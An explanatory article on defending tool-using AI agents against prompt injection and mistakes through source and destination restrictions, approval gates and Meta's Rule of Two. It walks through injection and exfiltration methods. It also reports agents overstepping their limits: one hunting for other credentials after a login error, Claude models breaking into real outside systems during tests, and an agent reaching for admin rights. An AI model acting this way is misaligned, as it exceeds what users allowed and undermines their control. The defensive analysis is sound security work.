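# Restricting data sources and requiring human escalation as safeguards for tool-using AI agents

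## Tool-using agents and how text can misdirect them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, fetches a web page or runs a command on a computer. Agents act on what they read, so a stranger can plant text in a web page or an email that makes an agent act against its user's interests. Agents also do damage without an attacker, by misreading a request or going further than the user wanted. Developers train models to avoid both problems, but training has only partly succeeded, so they also put controls around the model. Some of these controls limit which data the agent may read and where it may send data. Others require a person's approval before the agent takes a sensitive action, meaning one that is costly, irreversible or revealing of private data.

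### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. The program around the model joins the request to its own standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends all of this text, the prompt, to the model.
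2. The model answers with a request for a tool call: read the README.
3. The program runs the call and appends the file's contents to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back, and the model picks again. This time it might ask to edit the file.
5. When the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call, the loop ends.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, formalises this process. At step $t$ the agent's context is $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the actions so far and the $O$ terms are the observations, or what the tools returned. The model picks action $A_t$ based on $H_t$, the tools return $O_t$, and $O_t$ joins the context for step $t+1$. A web page that the agent fetched at step 2 is therefore still in the context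 at step 20, unless the program has trimmed or summarised the history.

The model only writes text that requests an action, such as opening a file or contacting a server, and ordinary code carries out the request. A developer can put a check in that code that holds regardless of what the model writes.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The user might have written the whole README in the example, or a stranger might have contributed half of it. Text the agent reads is trusted if it comes from the user or the developer, and untrusted if someone else could have written it, even when it arrives through a reputable channel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account of how the company restricts agents built on its Claude models, describes how a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a README with planted instructions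 into the model's context.

Prompts carry labels that mark where text came from. Codex assigns each item in a prompt a role, and Bolin lists four in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Many agents also have a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. But the labels are themselves tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the same sequence as everything else, and the model has to learn to treat text according to its label.

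Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect the way a model interprets text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as user text. The score depended on how the text sounded, and the labels had almost no effect. This detailed analysis covers only gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier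 showed the least role confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers have a complete fix, the parameterised query, which makes the database engine treat the input as data no matter what it contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer nowhere to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate machinery for instructions and data. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with less authority can trick into acting for them, and whose confusion may never go away entirely.

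Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the indirect form as one in which the attacker never interacts with the model. The attacker instead puts instructions in a page, email, document or tool result that the agent has good reason to retrieve. David C gives the example of a CV that contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Microsoft (2025) notes that such text can be white on a white background, so the user never sees it, and that images, audio and video can also carry instructions. The usual harms are exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it, and actions the user did not intend, such as sending a message to colleagues from the user's account.

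In direct injection, the instructions arrive in the user's message. Microsoft reserves the term for cases where the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a dealer's chatbot into a large discount. But a user can also pass on an attacker's instructions unknowingly. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator, with a prompt ready to paste. The employee ran it, and in 24 of 25 repetitions Anthropic's coding agent sent credentials to an outside address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) drops the distinction between direct and indirect injection. The distinction is still useful for choosing a safeguard, because limiting which websites an agent may read does not block text that its user pastes in.

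### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature of the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and injection is only one of them.

Four causes can lead an agent to take actions its user does not want. The most mundane is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began to search the machine for other credentials that might work. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it might delete a resource that colleagues are using because it mistook it for a test copy. In prompt injection, a file or page that the agent opens for the user's task redirects it to the attacker's task. The remaining cause is a misaligned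 model, which in the standard case means a model pursuing a goal of its own.

When Anthropic drew up this list, it reported not having seen the fourth cause in practice. An assessment it published in September 2026 makes that harder to maintain. The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had at first called three of the incidents closer to operational failures. After further review, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had read the evidence selectively, in favour of continuing, and had gone ahead despite the risk of real harm. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight, so the incidents look more like extremely reckless overeagerness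 than like a model pursuing its own plans.

An observer who sees only the action often cannot tell what caused it. The same deletion could come from excess zeal, a mistaken belief or a planted instruction. Anthropic concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action.

### Defences inside the model and controls around it

Model-level defences change how the model responds to what it reads. Developers train it to prioritise the user's instructions, or write warnings into its system prompt. Anthropic describes these defences as shaping what an agent tends to do. Architectural controls, such as file permissions, network limits and isolated machines, determine which actions it can take.

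Model-level defences have become much better. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on the later Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

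These figures are impressive and may be good enough for an agent with little access, but they are less reassuring at scale. If ten thousand agents read the same planted text, a 0.1% success rate still means about ten successful attacks. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of around 2%, if the scenarios are treated as independent trials. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's robustness. Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which human testers routinely reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while they relied on the current class of language models. They proposed designing the surrounding system so that, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential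 action.

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. One example is Spotlighting, in which Microsoft marks external text with special characters and tells the model not to obey the marked text. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even when the system contains a language model with unpredictable output. A permission check that refuses to open a confidential file is deterministic, because no wording in the prompt can change the result. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but concedes that nobody yet has one for detecting injections. A deterministic defence also guarantees only what its rule covers, so if the developer has permitted access to the wrong file, the check will always allow it.

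Not every control outside the model is deterministic. Some products have a second model screen the agent's proposed actions, but both that model and a person reviewing an action can make mistakes, just as the first model can.

### The two safeguards

A source restriction is an enforced limit on which data can enter the agent's context, and a destination restriction is an enforced limit on where the agent can send data or cause effects. Either can take the form of an allowlist, which names the permitted items and refuses everything else. A company might let a support agent read only its own manuals, or run a coding agent with the network switched off. Source restrictions work mainly against injection, since text that never reaches the context cannot steer the agent. They also protect secrets, because an agent that never receives a password cannot leak it, whether through an attack, a mistake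 or excess zeal. Destination restrictions limit the damage from all four causes. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Restriction cannot prevent harm within the permitted area, so an agent with the right to edit a project folder can still ruin the folder. It also makes the agent less useful, though a designer may not need every limit at once, because data theft requires the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

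Escalation hands a pending decision to a person. An approval gate, which is code outside the model, blocks the tool call until someone approves it. In Microsoft's example, Copilot in Outlook drafts an email but leaves the user to approve the text and send it. Escalation can in principle stop a bad action from any of the four causes, if the policy requires approval for that action. It is particularly suited to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, where the right action depends on what the user meant. In another of Anthropic's logged cases, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent began deleting the shared copies on the server. The user may have meant only the local ones. An allowlist cannot determine which the user meant, but a quick question to the user would have settled it. The weak point is the reviewer, whose attention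 declines as requests accumulate (approval fatigue). Microsoft advises developers to expect some injections to succeed, and treats the human check on risky actions as the last line of defence.

Neither safeguard depends on the model recognising an attack. A destination check compares an address with a list, and an approval gate responds to the kind of call the model has requested. Both work the same way whether the request came from the user, a misunderstanding or text planted by an attacker. In the February phishing exercise, the instruction came from the model's own user, so the model had nothing suspicious to notice. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and file access could have stopped the attack. An approval request would have gone to the employee the email had already fooled.

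All this holds only where code enforces the limits. Codex's prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission, but on their own these are a model-level defence, and injected text can compete with them. According to Bolin, the sandbox that Codex describes to the model, an isolated area with limits on files and network, also applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

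## Three properties that are dangerous in combination

How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on what else the agent can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can place text where such an agent will read it can instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

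A single tool can have all three properties. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file), open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes). The ability to send data out is easy to overlook because any web request can do it, even one that loads an image. When researchers report this kind of data theft, vendors usually block the route the attack used to send the data. That does little to protect users who combine tools from several vendors, since no single vendor controls the combination.

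### From stolen data to harmful actions

The trifecta covers only data theft. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), Dongol considers an agent that a user has asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Instructions planted in the invoice could make the agent pay a second person as well, or delete Bob's email afterwards. Neither attack requires sending private data anywhere.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within one session, meaning one run with a single context:

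- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it alters something, such as by overwriting a file, deleting an email or making a payment. Meta also widened the trifecta's "private data" to include sensitive systems, such as a company's production settings. The invoice agent has all three properties because it reads an email from outside, has access to a bank account and can make payments. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start again with a fresh context, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

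The name comes partly from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for the code behind Google's Chrome browser. It lets developers combine at most two of three risks: untrustworthy inputs, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privilege. Browser developers can often switch to a safer language. Agent developers have no equivalent option because, in Meta's view, susceptibility to injection is an unsolved weakness of all language models. Meta's three properties therefore all concern what surrounds the model.

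Meta's argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, so designers must assume that some will take hold.
2. The worst attacks need a complete chain, in which untrusted text enters (A), gains access to something valuable (B) and produces an outside effect (C).
3. Removing any one link breaks the chain, whatever the injected text contains.

Meta concludes that following the rule reduces the severity of an attack deterministically. A prompt injection may still steer the agent, but it cannot cause the worst results.

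### Email-Bot in three designs

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains a hidden instruction to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. With all three properties, Email-Bot can carry out the whole attack. Meta describes a way to remove each property, with two options for C:

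| Property removed | What Email-Bot may do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | Read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Source restriction |
| B, sensitive access | Read any mail and send freely, but with no sensitive data or systems in reach | Source restriction on private data, plus isolation |
| C, outside effects | Read everything, but send new mail only to trusted recipients | Destination restriction |
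| C, outside effects | Read everything, but send only after a person has checked the draft | Approval gate |

Each design limits what Email-Bot can do. If it reads only friends' mail, it cannot summarise a message from a new client. Without sensitive data, it can hardly serve as an email assistant, since inboxes are private. Meta's example of this design is a test environment. Willison (2026) considers outgoing communication by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this in ChatGPT by limiting outbound network requests, though planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

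Limiting Email-Bot to a list of trusted recipients stops an attacker from receiving stolen mail directly, but a hijacked bot could still send phishing messages to the user's friends, who would probably be on the list. Meta names such messages as one of the harms a hijacked Email-Bot could do. A person who reads each draft could stop both attacks.

The approval version also shows that the same design can fit both the rule's main requirement and its exception. An Email-Bot that reads strangers' mail, searches the inbox and sends approved drafts can be described as "A and B only" or as "all three, with supervision". In practice, the rule lets designers choose between restricting an agent and requiring it to ask for approval.

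### Whether detection is still unreliable

When Meta published the rule in October 2025, the evidence strongly supported Meta's pessimism about detection. That month, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules). The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Willison (2025) reports in *Prompt injection* that, in the new tests, attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

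Newer results are harder to reconcile with the premise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models when an automated classifier also checked their actions. However, the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result does not show how well the newer models resist attackers who adapt to them. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past the same safeguard in three of five runs less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a determined attacker can succeed.

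No detector is guaranteed to catch every attack, which is the premise the argument needs. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an adversary will look for the 1% that gets through. That standard is too strict for an agent with little to damage. Meta presents the rule as provisional, applying until research makes detection reliable.

### Harm without private data

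Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or systems, and that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write to and communicate with only those systems that do not affect its user's security, for example because it runs in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

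The reply meets the objection, but it depends mostly on how B is defined. If every system where an agent could do serious damage counts as sensitive, then serious damage requires B by definition. The designer still has to work out which systems are sensitive. Ayzenberg's test also concerns harm to the agent's own user, but a hijacked research agent with no private data could still send spam to strangers. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule does not address.

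Giving an agent only the tools its task requires does not always prevent this problem. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that an injection can do real harm only by leaking private data or by triggering something outside the agent's permissions, but whether this holds depends on how specific the permissions are. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran an agent on simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks and allowed it only the functions that each task needed. Injections still succeeded in 52 of 747 runs, all through permitted functions. About half of these sent money to the attacker through the function that the agent needed to pay a bill, because the permission to make payments did not limit who could receive them.

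Untrusted text can also do harm without any tool call. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes judgment manipulation, in which text skews an agent's decision without posing as a command. If an attacker adds text that has no bearing on the correct answer, the decision should stay the same. Boastful language in a scientific paper, for example, should not raise the score that an AI reviewer gives it. An agent that can only read and report may fail this test, and its user may then act on the bad advice. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, which is reasonable for a restaurant recommendation but less so for advice about a large investment.

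### Which inputs count as trustworthy

To remove A, a designer has to decide which sources to trust. Chromium trusts a source only if the browser can prove cryptographically that the data comes from a business Chromium's developers trust. Meta's example of close friends falls well short of that standard, because a friend can forward a stranger's message and an attacker can take over a friend's mailbox. *Trident* (2026), a proposed architecture for securing agents, treats every data source as untrusted by default, and nothing that happens while the agent runs can change this. This policy avoids misplaced trust, but under it any agent that reads outside material has A, so the designer must give up B or C or add supervision.

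Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers and tested it with a malicious email. One read email, another checked invoices, a third coordinated the work and kept the bank's list of payees, and the other two approved and made payments. The malicious email came from a known supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice and a planted instruction to change the supplier's bank details. A filter that accepted known addresses would have let it through.

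The team also exposed a second problem. Each agent kept the Rule of Two on its own: the email agent, for instance, could read untrusted messages but had no private records and no power to pay. But the agents passed text to one another. Alhindi therefore applied the rule to the team as a whole. Let $R(U)$ be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and $R(P)$ the set that private data can reach. Let $F(a)$ be the set of functions that agent $a$ can call. The team breaks the rule if

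$$\exists a \in R(U) \cap R(P) \text{ such that } F(a) \text{ includes a function with property C.}$$

The condition is that untrusted text and private data can both reach at least one agent that can act. Four of the five agents met it.

The live runs matched the analysis. In 23 of 40 runs, the planted instruction travelled through two agents to the coordinator, and in 7 runs the coordinator changed the supplier's account. No money went to the attacker, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that passed on only four fields extracted from each invoice. In 40 further runs, the instruction reached no agent and no account changed. The experiment used one attack email and gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate of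 7 in 40 is weak evidence about current systems. But the text's route does not depend on the model, and a designer who checked each agent separately would have missed it.

### Mistakes that need no attacker

An agent can satisfy the rule and still do serious damage by mistake. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that even a cooperative agent may pass a sensitive value from one tool to another. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a user wanted read-only access to billing and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

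Meta accepts that the rule does not cover such cases. It lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. It also warns that approval can fail when users confirm without reading.

A later Meta product shows how hard the rule is to apply to a general assistant. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a personal agent that can connect to a user's email, act on the user's behalf and work in the background. Such an agent has all three properties, often with nobody watching. In 2025 Meta had predicted that background agents would be difficult to fit into the rule, because stopping to ask a person can be disruptive or ineffective. Muse's designers assumed that the agent would make mistakes and that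 attackers would sometimes reach it through the data it reads. They kept real credentials hidden from the agent and routed all its external interactions through a component called Sentinel, which it cannot override. The rule permits this form of supervision as an alternative to asking a person, but the user's protection depends on how well Sentinel's checks work.

### Switching configuration within a session

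An agent can change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, so it has A and C. When it later needs the company's internal systems, the program around the model grants access and disables communication, which leaves the agent with A and B.

Meta calls this a one-way switch. It cannot safely run in reverse, because whatever the agent has read stays in its context. When the agent opens an internal record, it may already be following instructions from a web page. Those instructions can make the agent read the record but not send it anywhere, as long as communication stays off until the session ends. The program must also block changes to the internal systems, since C includes changing state.

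Other switches are unsafe because what the agent has already read stays in its context. Suppose an agent reads private records, loses access to them, and then starts browsing the web. It appears to have exchanged B for A, but the records are still in its context, and instructions on a malicious page could cause the agent to send them out. Similarly, a stranger's email can still influence an agent after it switches to trusted sources. A program can withdraw a tool at any moment, but it cannot stop a model from using text that remains in its context. Within a session, C is therefore the only one of the three that a program can reliably take away once the agent has used it.

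A fresh session removes both the private records and the untrusted text, unless something such as saved notes or a summary carries them over. In Alhindi's payment team, the approval and payment agents had no direct link to the email agent, but untrusted text could still reach them through notes in a shared ledger.

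## Limiting what an agent may read and where it may send data

The agents in Alhindi's payment team were authorized to read the firm's shared ledger, even though it could contain a stranger's instructions to them. Permission to read a source is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to read, so a source restriction has to address both permission and safety.

### Access, accuracy and authorship

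A designer who is deciding whether an agent may read a source has three things to find out:

- Access: may the agent see this data?
- Accuracy: is the content correct and up to date?
- Authorship: could a stranger have written instructions into it?

Access, injection and accuracy are separate concerns, and a source can raise one without raising the others. An agent may read its owner's inbox, but anyone who knows the address can write to it. A colleague's salary record may be accurate and free of planted text, but the agent should still not open it. An old company manual may give the wrong opening hours even though no outsider has ever edited it. Ordinary permission systems control access, but they don't check who wrote the content, which is what the risk of injection depends on.

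*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which sources may supply values for an agent's sensitive actions. The system requires both integrity and authorization. Integrity means that nobody can forge the record of where a value came from, and authorization means that the user has chosen that source for the task. A cryptographically signed advertisement has integrity because the signature proves who sent it, but it lacks authorization if the user never asked for it. The system accepts values from only three origins: the user's own request, an authenticated source that the request names, and the user's protected records, such as a shop's log of completed orders. It treats everything else the agent reads as a place where an attacker could plant text.

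A source restriction filters text by where it came from, because planted text has become hard to recognise from its content. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 injection that looked like a routine work email about a restructuring and succeeded in half of the tests. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

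### Forms of source restriction

The tightest restriction in common use limits the agent to a closed document collection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions from the company's internal documents. They rate the risk of injection as low, partly because the company could probably find out which employee planted the text. If the collection is too large to check by hand, they suggest screening it with an injection detector. They also discuss a chatbot that answers from medication leaflets, which they assume are free of injections because regulators watch the pharmaceutical industry closely.

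An agent that handles email cannot work from a closed collection, but a program can filter messages by sender. The filter must use an identity that the mail system has authenticated because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a phisher can put the name of the user's bank in the body and the display name but cannot forge a properly checked signature. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's instructions, the program can compare each message's authenticated sender with Alice's address and ignore messages that don't match. This fails if an attacker has taken over Alice's account, as in Alhindi's test with the supplier's mailbox.

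Developers can restrict an agent's web access with a list of sites. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a function that retrieves pages for Claude. A developer can list either the domains Claude may use or the domains it may not. Permitting a domain also permits its subdomains, but the developer can limit an entry to one part of a site, such as its blog. Anthropic also warns about lookalike domain names that use letters from other alphabets.

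A site list controls which websites an agent reads, but not who wrote the text on them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) names user reviews and embedded third-party content among the places where injections appear. An honest shop may still publish a stranger's instructions in its reviews. Site lists are better suited to keeping an agent off sensitive sites. Anthropic, for example, blocks its Claude for Chrome extension from banking sites and some other sensitive sites.

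A more precise method is to hide particular fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that has to know when its user is free. Whoever sends a calendar invitation writes its description and could hide instructions in it. The designer can let the assistant see free slots but withhold the descriptions. The assistant can still make bookings without them, but it can no longer tell its user what a meeting is about.

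In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Firefox's agent received a page only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, and then only the text of the outer page, with no sign that any embedded content existed. Microsoft Edge's Copilot apparently received no embedded frames either, but it freely read several open tabs from different sites.

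Designers can also limit an agent's access to what its user is allowed to access. If an employee asks a company's booking assistant about a colleague's private appointments, and the assistant has only the employee's permissions, the calendar will block the request. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same rule for the business version of Chrome, where employees' agents cannot access or export data that the employees themselves cannot.

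This rule deals only with access, so a colleague can still write instructions into an event that the employee is entitled to see. The user's own access may also be very wide. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome's agent can reach the same sites as the user, including those the user has signed in to. Most people would want an agent shopping for shoes to have much less access.

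An agent's memory needs limits too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Perplexity's Comet could draw on earlier chats about other websites. They suggest that a false phone number from a phishing page could enter an agent's memory this way, and the agent might repeat it weeks later when the user asks how to contact the bank. Limiting which pages the agent can open today would not stop it from repeating the number.

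Some products have the agent read cached (stored) copies of web pages instead of live ones. This limits the agent to pages that someone has stored, but it is a weak restriction because a cache that covers much of the public web excludes few attackers. The main benefit is that the agent can read a page without contacting the site that published it.

### How reading sends data

To fetch a live page, an agent has to send the page's URL to the website. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can leak private data, because a URL has room for extra text after the site's name and websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. An attacker might get an agent to load a URL containing the user's email address or the title of a private document, then read the data in the site's log. The user might see nothing, since agents often load images and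 preview links in the background.

A tool that only retrieves pages can have property C in Meta's Rule of Two, the ability to communicate externally. Removing an agent's email and posting tools does not stop it from sending data out if it still has a web browser. Anthropic warns developers that its fetch tool creates a risk of exfiltration wherever Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It suggests switching the tool off, capping the number of requests or permitting only domains known to be safe.

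Who receives an agent's request matters more than whether the tool reads or writes. Searching a company's own database and opening a stranger's web page are both reads, but the search request goes to a system that already holds the company's data, while the page request goes to the stranger.

### Forms of destination restriction

A restriction on where an agent may send data has to cover every server the agent contacts, including those it contacts only to read something, because requests carry information. OpenAI, using terms from security engineering, says an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Destination restrictions limit the sinks an attacker can use.

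The bluntest way to limit where an agent can send data is to turn off its network access. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more selective option in Codex, where a developer can turn on internet access, list the domains the agent may contact and limit the types of request it may make.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough for a general assistant. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first address alone can miss the final destination. People also visit far more sites than any list will contain, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings that users would learn to click through. A program can deal with forwarding by checking each address along the way, but the size of the web makes the second problem harder to solve.

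OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the reputation of the site:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, a program looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
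4. If it is missing, the program either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user, who must then decide whether to open it.

The check assumes that an address which exists independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. It does not test whether the site is trustworthy, so a malicious page passes if the crawler has found it, and the page's text can then enter the agent's context. OpenAI therefore promises only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through the address itself. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written by a security researcher who had reported the original problem in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that some leakage remains possible.

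Anthropic lets Claude's fetch tool load an address that the user typed or a search returned, but not one that the model composed. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic had tightened this rule by July 2026 to stop the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. The rule does not require an index of the public web, but it works only if attackers cannot control which addresses enter the conversation.

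A system can also check data before sending it. OpenAI describes a mechanism called Safe Url, which tries to detect when an address would pass information from the conversation to a third party. If it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent find another way.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Browsers strongly restricted where data could go long before they had agents. A browser tells websites apart by their origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read content from another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next. An agent that works across tabs can undo this protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this in ChatGPT Atlas's Agent Mode, where a page they controlled obtained content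 from a different origin through the agent.

Chrome's answer is a design called Agent Origin Sets, which Parker set out in December 2025. Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online grocer. The full design works as follows:

1. The planner, which is the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes the origins it wants to use.
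2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. It never sees the content of web pages, so text on the recipe site cannot address it directly.
3. The recipe site goes into the read-only set. The grocer goes into the read-writable set, where the agent may click and type as well as read. The user's bank goes into neither.
4. If the recipe page contains an iframe, which is an embedded page from elsewhere and often an advertisement, Chrome withholds its content from the model unless its origin is in one of the sets.
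5. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vets the agent's actions, checks that the origin is relevant before Chrome loads it. The same check applies when a page moves to a new origin by itself.
6. If the model writes a web address, a deterministic check allows it only if the address is known and public.

Let $R$ be the read-only set and $W$ the read-writable set. The agent can read from anything in $R \cup W$, but it can act only in $W$. A hijacked agent can therefore carry data from one site to another along at most

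$$|W|\,(|R| + |W| - 1)$$

routes. In the grocery example there is one route, from the recipe site to the grocer. An unrestricted agent that could act on 20 signed-in sites would have 20 × 19, or 380. Text planted in the recipe's comments might still make the agent order the wrong food, or type something from the recipe page into the grocer's forms. But it could not make the agent open the bank's site or post on the recipe site.

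This count leaves out information in web addresses. When the agent loads a page from a read-only origin, it sends that origin an address, which can contain data, so "read-only" limits only what the agent may do on the page. The check for known, public addresses covers this gap, much as OpenAI's check does.

The design also covers material from outside the web. Chrome sorts the agent's other tool calls into reads and writes, and checks that each is appropriate for the task. The planner can use pages the user has deliberately shared, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

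Chrome can enforce the sets strictly once they exist. Deciding which origins belong in them is harder because relevance is a matter of judgement, and a model makes that judgement for new origins. The planner may already have read planted text when it proposes an origin. That text cannot reach the gating function directly, but it could lead the planner to propose a malicious site with a plausible name. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the decision holds up against malicious input.

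Google first shipped a partial version of the design that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explained that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how the limits affected users' tasks, and said that the team would tune the system. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini a month or two later, it read iframes from other origins when asked to summarise a page. This is expected from a version that does not track reading separately, but it is not conclusive, since a request to summarise a page arguably makes everything on the page relevant. Their simple injection failed because the model refused to follow it, so the protection they observed came from the model's training.

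In August 2026, Berschadski described Chrome as limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, without distinguishing between reading and acting. Google tells users that the agent chooses which sites to use, that it may share personal information with them, and that its safeguards do not protect against every risk. Chrome also asks for confirmation before purchases and certain other steps. Limiting origins protects most against sites unrelated to the task, and less against the agent giving too much information to an allowed site.

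### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that removes ways of sending data out, without relying on a model to classify sites as relevant. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI designed it for a small group of people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

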